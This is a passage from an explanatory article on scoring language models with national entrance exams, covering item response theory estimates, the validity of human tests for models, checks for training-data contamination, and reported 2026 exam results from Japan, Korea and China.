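| 2 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 0.002 |

The weights come from the prior, an assumption about abilities that the scorer makes before seeing any answers. Here it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so extreme abilities count for less. The estimate is a weighted average of the possible abilities:

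estimate = Σ(*θ* × weight × probability) / Σ(weight × probability)

Ana's estimated ability is 0.20 and Bruno's is −0.44. Bruno's is lower because an able candidate rarely misses the easy item, while a weak one can get the other two right by guessing. Inep's calculation works the same way but uses 40 levels of ability instead of five.

Under the Rasch model, Ana and Bruno would get the same estimate. The probability of a pattern with *r* right answers is then

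*k* × e^(*rθ*) / [(1 + e^(*θ* − *b*₁)) × (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*₂)) × (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*₃))]

Only *k* depends on which items the candidate got right. Since *k* doesn't change with ability, it cancels out of the weighted average, and only the number of right answers matters.

### Ten models on Brazil's scale

In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto gave ten models the ENEM multiple-choice papers from 2022 and 2023, which together have 358 valid items. They made 54 runs with different prompts and collected 19,332 answers. They estimated the models' abilities using the official values of *a*, *b* and *c* and the same prior as Inep, the normal distribution from the example above.

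They also fitted a model of their own to candidates' answers, which estimates four abilities together, one for each subject area. A strong result in one subject can then slightly raise the estimate for another. This made little difference, since none of the 40 estimates moved by more than 0.12. These are the four best results in natural sciences:

| Model | Right answers out of 45 | Ability, official values | Ability, four-subject model |
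|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 42 | 2.59 | 2.67 |
| o3 | 43 | 2.54 | 2.64 |
| o4-mini | 42 | 2.41 | 2.49 |
| o1 | 42 | 2.31 | 2.39 |

o1 and o3-mini both scored 93.33%, but their estimated abilities differ by 0.28. Each missed three items, so the whole difference comes from which three they missed. o3 got one more item right than o3-mini and still received a slightly lower estimate.

A gap of 0.28 is too small to show that o3-mini is better at science. If the 45 items had typical values of *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the standard error of each estimate would be between 0.3 and 0.4.

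Larger gaps are more informative, though simpler methods can often find them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same overall accuracy (74.9% and 75.4%) but very different abilities in mathematics (−0.30 and 1.71). A single accuracy figure hides this difference, as Taschetto and Fileto point out, but accuracy by subject also reveals it, since GPT-4o got 30% in mathematics and DeepSeek R1 got 68%.

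The published estimate of Llama 4 Scout's ability in mathematics, 0.92, may be a misprint. Scout got 27%, when guessing among five options would get about 20%, and Llama 4 Maverick got 32% but has an estimated ability of −0.52. It is hard to see how any pattern of answers could place Scout almost one standard deviation above the average candidate.

### Near full marks, the prior takes over

If a test taker gets everything right, the answers alone can't give a finite estimate of ability. A higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. The prior keeps the estimate finite by assigning low probability to very high abilities.

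To show how much this matters, the table below compares the usual prior with one twice as wide. It uses an invented test of 45 identical items, again with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2.

| Right answers | Estimate with prior SD of 1 | Estimate with prior SD of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 45 | 2.76 | 3.68 |

With 27 right answers, the choice of prior hardly affects the estimate, because the answers make any ability far from 1 very improbable. With all 45 right, the answers rule out only low abilities. A test taker with an ability of 3 would get a perfect paper 52% of the time, and one with an ability of 4 would get one 91% of the time. A perfect paper barely distinguishes the two, so the estimate depends largely on the prior.

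o3 got all 45 humanities items right, and its estimated ability was 2.69. The prior implies that about one candidate in 280 is above that level, which is a reasonable assumption about Brazilian school leavers. Nobody drew o3 from that population, so there is no particular reason to apply the assumption to it. The result shows that o3 is very good at these questions, but the 2.69 should not be treated as a precise measurement.

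### Do models find the same questions hard?

An ability estimate is a fair summary only if the test taker does better on easy items than on hard ones. Lei and colleagues checked this for the 2024 Gaokao by fitting a Rasch curve to models' scoring rates. The fit was poor, with an R² of about −0.22.

R² compares the errors of the curve with those of a flat line at the average score:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the curve) / (sum of squared errors from the average)

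R² is 1 if the curve predicts every score exactly and 0 if it does only as well as predicting the model's average score for every question. Suppose the curve predicts scoring rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for an easy, a medium and a hard question, but the model scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The curve's squared errors add up to 0.26. Predicting the average, 0.7, for all three would give 0.14, so R² is 1 − 0.26/0.14 = −0.86. A value of −0.22 means that the curve's squared errors add up to 22% more than those from predicting the average.

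The Rasch curve can have a negative R² because its steepness is fixed, so it predicts lower scores on harder questions even if the language model's scores don't fall. A straight line fitted by least squares can't have a negative R² on its own data, because a flat line at the mean score would already give an R² of zero.

A low R² doesn't by itself show that models behave differently from students. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of an exam and a 90% chance in the other half. Each answer is either right or wrong, so luck causes most of the variation, and even a curve with exactly the right probabilities would have an R² of only about 0.02. Lei and colleagues compared the models with a theoretical human curve but did not report how well that curve fitted real students' answers. The negative R² suggests a bad fit, but without that comparison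 it isn't clear how unusual such a fit is.

The difficulty ratings are another weakness, because they did not come from candidates' results. Lei and colleagues combined human annotations with Elo ratings, which turn the results of pairwise comparisons into scores, and used language models for some of the judgements. They report correlations of up to 0.94 between the combined ratings and those of human experts.

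Research cited in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that experts' ratings of difficulty agree only moderately with measured difficulty. Language models seem to be poor judges of it. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM items from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with the official difficulty values (*b*). With each model's best prompt, the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

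All ten models rated the items as easier than they were. o3's estimates were too low by about 3 points on average, or two standard deviations on the ability scale. Giving every item the average difficulty would have produced a typical error of 1.19 points, while the models' errors ranged from 1.40 to 2.25. Brant and colleagues made the task somewhat harder than necessary by translating the items into English and replacing images with descriptions.

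Errors in the difficulty ratings make any link between difficulty and scores look weaker. If models' scores correlated at −0.6 with true difficulty, and the ratings correlated at 0.5 with it, the expected correlation between scores and ratings would be −0.3. Some of the poor fit in GAOKAO-Eval could therefore come from the ratings rather than the models.

When Lei and colleagues replaced human difficulty with the number of tokens OpenAI's o1 used to reason about each question, R² rose to 0.10. A question that takes o1 a long time may be hard for other models too, even if people find it easy. But about 90% of the variation remained unexplained, so the length of o1's reasoning is not a good measure of difficulty for models either.

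The models tested in GAOKAO-Eval, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, predate the June 2024 exam and, unlike many newer models, did not reason at length before answering. The models that Pyeon and colleagues tested in late 2025 did much worse on four-mark questions than on easier ones, as students would. The GAOKAO-Eval result should therefore not be taken as a description of current models.

### Comparing models with real students

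Students' actual results show how hard a question is for them, so nobody has to judge its difficulty. Takami and colleagues have these results for 44 questions from Japan's national assessment of ninth-graders, which 928,509 pupils took. The assessment isn't an entrance exam, but it shows how much the difficulty of a subject can differ between models and students.

On the four open questions in Japanese, the students averaged 71%, and none of the 11 models scored above 37.5%. These questions included writing characters from dictation, which every model failed. They would count as easy on a scale based on students' results, though four questions are very few. On the ten open questions in mathematics, the students averaged 53% and GPT-5 scored 85%.

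The data also include how often students gave each kind of answer. On one question about even numbers, for example, 20.0% gave a complete proof of one particular form and 19.6% left it blank. Takami and colleagues leave comparing models with these distributions to future work.

Locatelli and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk answer 184 questions from the 2022 ENEM without writing out any working. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the share of candidates who chose it. In every subject except mathematics, the models' answers were closer to those of richer candidates.

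This could have meant that the models were biased towards richer candidates, so Locatelli and colleagues looked at individuals. For each candidate, they calculated the average probability that a model would give the same answers. For GPT-3.5, this overlap was roughly

0.100 + 0.628 × (share of questions the candidate got right)

A candidate who gets half the questions right has an expected overlap of 0.41 with the models' answers, and one who gets 90% right has an expected overlap of 0.67. Accuracy alone explained 89% of the variation in overlap between candidates, and adding socioeconomic status explained no more. Richer candidates' answers were more like the models' because those candidates got more questions right, and two test takers who both answer a question correctly give the same answer.

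The comparison of distributions only weakly supports the conclusion that the models resemble no group of students, because it compares one test taker with a crowd. If 40% of candidates choose A and 30% choose B, any confident individual will look unlike the group. GPT-3.5 came closest to the candidates in every subject, probably because it was the least confident. It gave its top option an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4.

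A stricter test is whether models tend to choose the same wrong answers as students. Säuberli and colleagues ran this test on 18 open models, using 549 American school questions in reading, history and economics and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. The models were often far more confident than students, so they raised the temperature until the models' probabilities matched the students' answers as closely as possible. They chose the temperature on the same questions they used for the comparison, so the results are a best case.

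The models mostly failed to predict which wrong options students would choose. Only a few of the largest did better than a rule that gave every wrong option the same probability, and only on the easiest Cambridge reading questions. The models' confidence in the right answer was also a poor guide to how many students got it right. The correlation between the two was highest on the same Cambridge questions, at 0.32 to 0.56, and was negative on some history questions for fourth-graders. The models were much more similar to one another than to people.

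These models were fairly small and had to answer with just a letter, without any working, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. But a newer model had similar trouble when Zhou and colleagues tested it on 15 questions about subtracting fractions that 536 pupils had answered. They asked Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning turned on, 536 times to predict a typical pupil's answers. The question difficulties estimated from its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with those estimated from the pupils' answers.

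The correlation rose to 0.86 when each prompt listed which of five skills the imagined pupil had mastered, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real pupils. With the right instructions, a model can make mistakes in a human-like pattern without having the pupils' gaps in knowledge, so such a pattern does not prove that a model solves problems as students do.

### Is a human test valid for a model?

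Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that a language model's exam scores can't be read as measurements of human traits. They compare testing a model this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 wouldn't mean it was dead.

They give two main reasons. The first is that test designers calibrate a test on a particular population, and its properties may change outside that population. The SAT, for instance, is written for older teenagers, so nobody would use it to assess young children. The second is that the trait a test measures may not exist in the same form in a model. Students who are good at algebra tend to be good at related tasks, which is why a single number for mathematical ability is useful. A model's skills may be grouped differently.

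Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. For an exam, it means that a student and a model of equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly:

P(right | *θ*, model) = P(right | *θ*, student)

If this condition fails, the same *θ* can describe two very different sets of skills. One can test it by fitting the curves separately to students' and models' answers and comparing the results. But that requires a representative sample of models, and Sühr and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what would count as one. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals.

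Calibrating an exam on models alone would avoid the comparison with people, but might not give stable item difficulties either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult items are for models in English and in other languages. On average, 48.3% of items in MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, as did 31.8% of items in MMLU.

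The main reply is that a score can measure success at a task without measuring a human trait. If a model earns 336 marks out of 360 under the official rules, it has done so whether or not it has anything like a student's mathematical ability. Sühr and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, and cite work in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. The models' accuracies changed, but their ranking stayed the same.

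They add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and the commercial models that take entrance exams are trained on different data. A tester who finds that one model beats another on the 2025 exam paper has shown only that it did better on that paper. To claim that it is generally better at such exams, the tester needs results from other exam papers, but not a theory of machine intelligence.

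The same distinction applies to ranks. The validity objection doesn't affect the claim that a model earned more marks than 99% of candidates on the same paper, but the claim that the model is more able than those candidates requires measurement invariance. ENEM ability estimates can be read in the same two ways. An estimate of 2.59 for o3-mini can serve as a score that takes account of which items it got right, but it doesn't establish that o3-mini has the scientific ability of a student with the same estimate.

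Success on an unseen physics paper is direct evidence that a model can answer school physics questions, perhaps for a tutoring service, however it finds the answers. It is much weaker evidence that the model could complete an engineering degree. Universities rely on entrance exams partly because students who do well on them tend to cope with the courses that follow. The same may not be true of models, so they would have to be tested on the coursework itself.

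The objection is strongest when people treat an exam result as a professional qualification. Sühr and colleagues warn that reports of models passing the American bar exam encourage misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The incident illustrates a kind of failure that a multiple-choice law paper would probably miss, because the candidate chooses from the options given and never has to find a real case. It doesn't show that exam results misled the lawyers.

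## Checking whether the model has seen the questions

A high score is evidence of ability only if the model worked out the answers instead of remembering them. Most developers don't publish their training data, so testers have to look for indirect signs that it contains the exam questions, and the usual checks can miss many of them.

### How exam questions reach a model

Past exam papers are easy to find in official archives and on the websites of coaching companies, which add worked solutions. A worked solution helps a model more than the question alone because it includes the method and the answer. Lei and colleagues collected the 2024 Gaokao papers online as soon as the exam ended, and candidates can post questions on forums within hours. The JEEBench and mmJEE-Eval benchmarks, which are free to download, provide more copies of exam questions. A model with web search can find a solution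 during the test even if it never trained on one.

Some developers deliberately look for exam material. To train their own model, WQX, Lei and colleagues used exam questions as search queries to find related pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They kept a page if reading it enabled a model to answer a question it had previously got wrong. This is a good way to find study material, but it also favours pages that contain the answer.

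Deleting exact copies of the test questions from the training data isn't enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and machine-written variants can remain, as Song, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*.

### Searching for the questions

Arora and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for 50 physics and chemistry questions from JEEBench and found none. They left out mathematics because its formulas are hard to match exactly. The search could not have found much, because C4 comes from a web crawl of April 2019, before the 2019 exam and all later ones.

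They also checked a 2023 Common Crawl index for several popular websites that publish full solutions. They found solutions to 30 of the 515 questions, so they estimated that about 6% of JEEBench is contaminated. But the crawl dates from around June 2023, and the version of GPT-4 they tested came out in March. The 6% is therefore the share of questions with solutions on certain websites, and the share that GPT-4 trained on could be higher or lower.

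GPT-4 scored 0.392 on those 30 questions, compared with 0.350 on the whole set. That might suggest memorisation, but 19 of the 30 were in chemistry, its best subject, and 11 were in mathematics. Its average scores in those subjects predict almost the same result:

(19 × 0.468 + 11 × 0.280) / 30 = 0.399

Removing the 30 questions lowered the overall score only to 0.347.

A search is more informative when the developer publishes the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) estimates that 24% of the questions in the MMLU benchmark appear word for word in the training data of the open model OLMo-2, compared with 1% for its predecessor. OLMo-2 scored 11 points higher on the humanities questions that were in its data than on those that weren't. But Llama 3.1 8B, from a different developer, had a larger gap of 14 points between the same two sets of questions. Llama may have trained on the same web pages,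 or the questions that are copied across the web may be easier.

Another check is to give the model the beginning of a question and ask for the rest. Arora and colleagues tried this with the same 50 questions, telling GPT-4 which year's exam each came from. They looked for details it couldn't have guessed, such as the numbers or the answer options, and found none. Finding no such details in 50 completions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A model may also have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

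### Comparing old papers with new ones

If a model has memorised old papers, it should do worse on a new one of equal difficulty. GPT-4 with self-consistency scored 0.338 on the 2023 JEE Advanced paper and 0.396 on the earlier ones. Arora and colleagues took the small gap as a sign of little contamination.

The 2023 paper had only 65 usable questions, so its score has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the gap. Including the uncertainty in the older score, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.18. The comparison therefore neither shows contamination nor rules out a substantial amount of it. Counting the 2022 paper as new would have given a larger sample, since most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, according to OpenAI's technical report.

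Even a full exam paper has too few questions to detect a modest effect. If a model scores 80% on old papers, a tester needs about 500 new questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than five years of JEE Advanced papers.

Zhang and colleagues compared six models' scores on GAOKAO-Bench's objective questions from 2010 to 2022 with their scores on objective questions from 2023. All six did worse on the new questions, by between 0.6 points (the June 2023 version of GPT-4) and 6.7 points (ChatGLM-6B). They attribute this to normal changes in difficulty, which is plausible. GAOKAO-Bench has about 137 objective entries per year, and a score on a sample of that size has a standard error of nearly 4 points. A harder exam would lower all six scores, so the fact that they all fell is little evidence that the models had seen the older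 questions. Three of the models, ChatGLM2-6B and two versions of Baichuan2, came out after the 2023 exam, so they could have trained on the new questions too.

Other exams give equally mixed results. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* found that scores did not fall consistently on recent exams. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition mathematics problems from before its training cutoff, the date its training data supposedly end. But only 29 problems were new to all the models they tested. The models did better on older International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but in some other competitions they did no better on older problems, or did worse.

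Comparing two models can separate contamination from difficulty. Suppose model A's training ended before both the 2024 and 2025 exams, and model B's ended between them. If A scores 4 points lower on the 2025 paper and B scores 10 points lower, difficulty explains about 4 points of B's drop. The other 6 could come from B's training data including the 2024 paper, though B may also be weaker on the topics that came up in 2025.

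### Cutoffs and release dates

Mukherjee and Ghosh kept the 2025 JEE Advanced paper separate to test for contamination. The exam was in May, and the official answers came out on 2 June. The table shows the seven models that scored at least 40% on the older papers.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | 2019–2024 papers | 2025 paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | January 2025 | 81.7% | 77.4% | −4.3 |
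| o3 | April 2025 | June 2024 | 77.4% | 72.7% | −4.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | August 2024 | 52.0% | 43.8% | −8.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | August 2024 | 40.9% | 37.1% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2024 | 84.8% | 79.5% | −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | September 2025 | January 2025 | 82.4% | 80.5% | −1.9 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | September 2025 | Unknown | 44.5% | 45.0% | +0.5 |

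Mukherjee and Ghosh conclude that contamination is modest and that it affects closed models more than open ones. The second conclusion is doubtful, because Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, had the largest drop, and many of the other open models scored so close to random guessing on the older exams that their scores could not fall much. The drops may also have causes other than contamination. GPT-5's drop is only about one and a half standard errors, and the 2025 exam may have been harder, since the top human score fell from 355 in 2024 to 332.

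They also write that the answers came out after the cutoff dates of the tested models, but list two of those dates as unknown. In the table, the scores of the four models released before the exam dropped by an average of 5.2 points, and those of the three released afterwards by 2.2. We would expect this difference if some of the later models had seen the 2025 exam paper, but with so few models and only 95 different questions, it could easily be chance.

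A stated cutoff before the exam is weaker evidence than a release date before it. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) warns that a cutoff does not list every document in the training data. A developer may also add newer material in later stages of training. GPT-5's stated cutoff is eight months before the exam, but the model was released three months after the exam, so the claim that it hadn't seen the questions depends on OpenAI's description of the training data.

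Lei and colleagues set a stricter rule for GAOKAO-Eval, admitting only open models released before 6 June 2024, just before that year's Gaokao. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and rerun the test on the same model. Their results also include GPT-4o, which isn't open. It came out before the exam, but a company can update a model on its own servers after release. The release-date rule excludes every later model, so each exam paper can test only one generation of models under these conditions.

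### Rewording the questions

A tester who has to use an old exam paper can change the questions. Suppose a question asks how far a stone falls from rest in 3 seconds. The answer is 45 metres (with *g* = 10 m/s²), but if the tester changes the time to 4 seconds, it becomes 80. A model that still answers 45 is probably recalling the original. If it answers 80, it has at least applied the method to new numbers, though it may have learned the method from the original solution.

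In *PertEval*, Li, Hu and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase multiple-choice questions from four MMLU subjects, sentence by sentence. They also reversed the order of the options, relabelled them, put them before the question, and asked the model being tested to judge each option separately. With all the changes combined, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 59.2%. It answered 55.5% of the questions correctly in both versions, so Li and colleagues conclude that the original score overestimated its knowledge by 25.8 points.

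Most of that drop probably has little to do with contamination. Paraphrasing alone lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 6.6 points, while putting the options before the question lowered it by 11.2. An unfamiliar layout can confuse a model even if it has never seen the question. After the changes, GPT-4 Turbo also chose a wrong option alongside the right one in 21.7% of its replies, up from 12%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it had memorised the correct options, but judging each option separately can also lead a model to choose more than one.

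The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of some questions. Human volunteers rated how well the meaning was preserved, and college mathematics scored below the 4 out of 5 that Li and colleagues considered acceptable. In a physics or mathematics question, replacing "at least" with "more than" can change the answer. Someone who knows the subject should solve every reworded question again.

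A drop after rewording is easier to interpret if the tester makes the same changes to a new paper:

effect of familiarity = (old original − old reworded) − (new original − new reworded)

If rewording the questions lowers a model's score by 8 points on old papers and by 5 on the new one, only 3 points are evidence of contamination, because the rewording alone accounts for the other 5.

Rewording can also hide contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (*Test of Time*, 2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of such papers and had models fill them in, accuracy was usually lower for papers published after the cutoff. On one set of papers, Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell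 from 48.1% to 42.9%.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues think the rewriting made the source material unrecognisable to the models. Or perhaps having read an abstract helps a model fill in a missing word but not do a long calculation. Either way, a tester comparing old and new exams should use the original wording, because rewritten questions may show no drop in scores on the new exams even if the model trained on the old ones.

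### When noise raises the score

Song and colleagues tried a more elaborate audit on 12 models. One copy of a model, the router, passes a question to another copy, the worker, which answers without seeing the original. In the clean condition, one router forwards the question as fully as it can. In the noisy condition, one to nine routers each delete some information, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions. Noise should make the question harder, so Song and colleagues interpret a higher score in the noisy condition as a sign that fragments of the question helped the model recall it.

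Five of the 12 models beat their clean score with one noisy router, and ten did with eight noisy routers. If each model had an even chance of beating its clean score, ten or more would do so about 2% of the time, but this was also the most extreme result among nine settings.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that a single router may lose part of a question even when it is meant to forward everything, and eight imperfect versions can fill in each other's gaps. Song and colleagues assume that the clean router loses very little, but they did not have a model answer the original questions directly. Technical faults may also have affected some of the scores. Qwen3.5-122B got 0 out of 100 in five noisy settings and 54 in another, although even random guessing would get some answers right. Qwen3.5-35B showed the largest gain, 26 points, but its clean score was only 16%.

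The audit would be more convincing with questions that the models could not have seen, such as those in a new exam paper. If noisy routers also raised the score on those questions, memorization could not explain the increase.

### A new question or a new kind of question

A new exam question may not require a new method, because exam setters reuse templates. This year's question about a falling stone may be last year's with different numbers. A model trained on thousands of similar questions can therefore do well on a paper it has never seen.

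To train WQX, Lei and colleagues collected more than 25 million exam questions from websites and books. After removing duplicates, they had 17.5 million, about 480 times as many as a student would answer at 50 a day for two years. They added textbook material and machine-written explanations, then trained an existing 20-billion-parameter model on the collection twice.

WQX scored 84.94% on GAOKAO-Bench, but this could be partly because it had seen the questions in training. They had been public for years, and Lei and colleagues don't mention removing them from the training data. WQX also took the 2024 Gaokao, which is a much better test of what it had learned.

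Whether training on exam-style questions is cheating depends on what the score is supposed to show. If the claim is that a model can pass the Gaokao, such training is ordinary preparation, since human candidates also practise on past papers and many pay coaching companies to teach them the standard question types. Training on the actual test questions is cheating, just as it would be for a candidate to see the paper in advance.

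Training for the exam matters more if the claim is about general reasoning. Song and colleagues distinguish skill at exams from the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and accept that exam skill is real and useful. A model trained for the exam and a general one could get the same mark but have very different abilities outside it. Coaching creates a similar problem when comparing students, though on a much smaller scale.

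Testers can partly measure how much familiarity helps a model by finding the closest past question to each new one. Teachers who haven't seen the models' answers can then sort the new questions into those that repeat an old solution with different details, those that combine familiar steps in a new way, and those that need an unfamiliar idea. If a model scores 95% on the first group and 60% on the last, familiarity may be helping it. But unfamiliar questions are often harder for everyone, so testers need students' scores on the same groups for comparison.

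### Testing a model in the days after an exam

The strongest test combines a new paper with models that already exist, and much of the work comes before the exam:

1. Choose the models before the exam. Download the weights of open models and record the exact versions of closed ones. Publish the prompts, settings and marking rules, and try them out on an old paper.
2. Get the new paper as soon as its release is permitted, turn off web search, and run every model the same day. Save each reply with its date and time.
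3. Run several years of old papers with the same models and settings, so that a change of prompt can't explain a difference between old and new.
4. Mark the answers with the official key once it is final. A provisional key from a coaching company is good enough for a first estimate if the report labels it as one.
5. Search for close matches to the new questions in past papers and coaching material. Report the score with and without them.
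6. Make the same changes of wording and numbers to samples of old and new questions, and have a teacher check every new answer.
7. Compare the new paper's difficulty with earlier years using candidates' results, when the organisers publish them.
8. List any model released after the exam separately, with its release date and stated cutoff.
9. Report the difference between old and new papers with its margin of error, and the smallest drop that the test could reliably have detected.

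Repeating this every year with the same open models would gradually solve the problem of small samples. Their weights don't change, so each new exam adds questions they can't have seen, and five or six years of JEE Advanced would provide enough questions to detect a five-point effect.

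## What the exams still tell apart

Even an exam paper that no model has seen may reveal little about the best models, because they now answer nearly every question correctly. It can reveal much more about cheaper models, and about how well models handle questions with figures or languages that researchers rarely test.

### Scores in 2026

The Tokyo startup LifePrompt gave two language models Japan's Common Test, a national multiple-choice exam held in January. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 96.9 out of 100 across 15 subjects and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 91.4, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) adds that OpenAI's model got full marks in nine subjects, including mathematics and chemistry, and did worst in Japanese.

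The University of Tokyo also sets its own papers, which require written answers. LifePrompt tested three models on these with the education company Kawaijuku. In the science stream, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550, 50 marks more than the best human candidate, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026). Gizchina writes that all three models beat every applicant, but Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* credits only OpenAI's and Google's models, not Claude Opus 4.5, with beating the top human score in the most selective track.

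Nagase (2026), which runs the Toshin cram schools, reported its own test of the university's papers in a March press release. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored above 80% in both sciences and humanities. All three got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper, though they had trouble reading figures. Claude came first with almost 90%, and GPT-5.2 came third.

GPT-5.2 came first in LifePrompt's test, which included the Common Test, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). The Common Test counts for 110 of the 550 marks. Even with full marks there, GPT-5.2 must have earned at least 393 of the other 440, or 89%. The order could differ from Nagase's because LifePrompt used older versions of Claude and Gemini, or because different people marked the written answers.

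The most recent results come from Korea's CSAT of 19 November 2026. *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) reports an unofficial test by Gu Yugyeom, a computing student at Soonchunhyang University. He gave the models the questions as text with the figures attached as images, and allowed no search or calculator.

| Model | Developer | Marks out of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 450 |
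| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 450 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 449.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 449.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 449.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 449.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 438 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 434.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 432.7 |
| K-Exaone 2.5 | LG AI Research | 414.7 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | 392.8 |
| Raon-1 Mini Preview | Krafton | 357.2 |
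| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | KT | 352.8 |

K-Exaone scored 100 in mathematics, 98 in Korean, 96 in English and 50 out of 50 in Korean history. It lost 35 marks in total, 29 of them in the "inquiry" subjects, which cover the sciences and social studies. Some of the models tested could not accept images, which may explain part of the gap between models.

Within a single year, mathematics has become much less useful for comparing models. Of the 24 models that Pyeon and colleagues tested on the November 2025 mathematics exam, only GPT-5 Codex scored 100. In 2026, a model that was 35 marks behind the leaders overall scored 100 in mathematics.

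### Eight models and two teachers

China's Gaokao includes long written answers, which might separate models better. In June 2026 the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News published *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, a test of eight models on that year's papers: Claude Opus 4.8, iFlytek's Spark X2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Doubao 2.1 Turbo, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2. The testers used each model's website with its reasoning setting at maximum, and gave every model the same prompts and one attempt. Two experienced teachers independently marked the open responses without knowing which model had written them.

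Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2 shared first place in science with 708 marks out of 750. In the humanities, only Spark X2 scored above 700, and Claude came fifth. According to the newspaper, 708 would put a student among the top scorers whose results Guangdong keeps hidden.

That comparison with students is unreliable because the testers did not have the official papers. They reconstructed the questions by comparing several versions circulating online, and they warn that some may differ from the real ones. They also used Shandong's geography paper because they could not get all of Guangdong's. All eight models answered the same questions, so these problems matter less for comparing the models with one another.

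Most of the differences came from the Chinese essay and the last mathematics problems. The essay marks ranged only from 53 to 57 out of 60. Qwen scored highest, losing one mark for writing 1,228 characters and two for an ordinary theme and a weak ending. GLM scored lowest, losing marks for familiar examples, a lack of individual detail, shallow discussion and an unoriginal theme. Despite its essay mark, Qwen came seventh of the eight in science.

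In mathematics, the models did about equally well on easy and medium questions. On the hardest ones, some skipped steps, and some used methods from outside the syllabus, which can lose marks even when the answer is right. Spark X2 lost 2 of the 17 marks on the final problem because it used university notation in one place.

The mathematics educator Wu Kang (吴康) told the newspaper that AI would get full marks on an ordinary Gaokao mathematics paper in about a year. A week earlier, 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) had reported full marks for Tencent's assistant Yuanbao on both national mathematics papers, and 142 out of 150 in Chinese. Other leading models lost marks on the first mathematics paper, mainly on four questions with long calculations or many cases. The article does not name those models, so readers cannot check the comparison. It also used questions that people had posted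 online from memory, one of which had the wrong letter for the unknown.

A model can also get full marks despite mistakes in its working. On one multi-correct question, Yuanbao wrote that exactly five lines met a condition, when there are more. It only needed to show that there were more than three, so it lost no marks. 智东西 also found gaps in its argument on a fill-in question, where only the answer is marked.

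### When a few marks decide the order

The ceiling effect is the loss of information when most test takers score near the maximum. Suppose that, over many papers, model A answers 99% of questions correctly and model B answers 98%, and that their mistakes are independent. A makes half as many mistakes as B, but on a 100-question paper it scores higher only about 61% of the time. They tie 21% of the time, and B scores higher the other 18%. If A's rate were 80% and B's 60%, A would again make half as many mistakes, but it would score higher 99.9% of the time.

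In the Korean results, a single question could decide who came first. Students choose two of the 17 inquiry subjects, but Gu had the models take all of them, then averaged the marks and doubled the result. Missing one three-mark question in one of these subjects therefore lowers a model's total by

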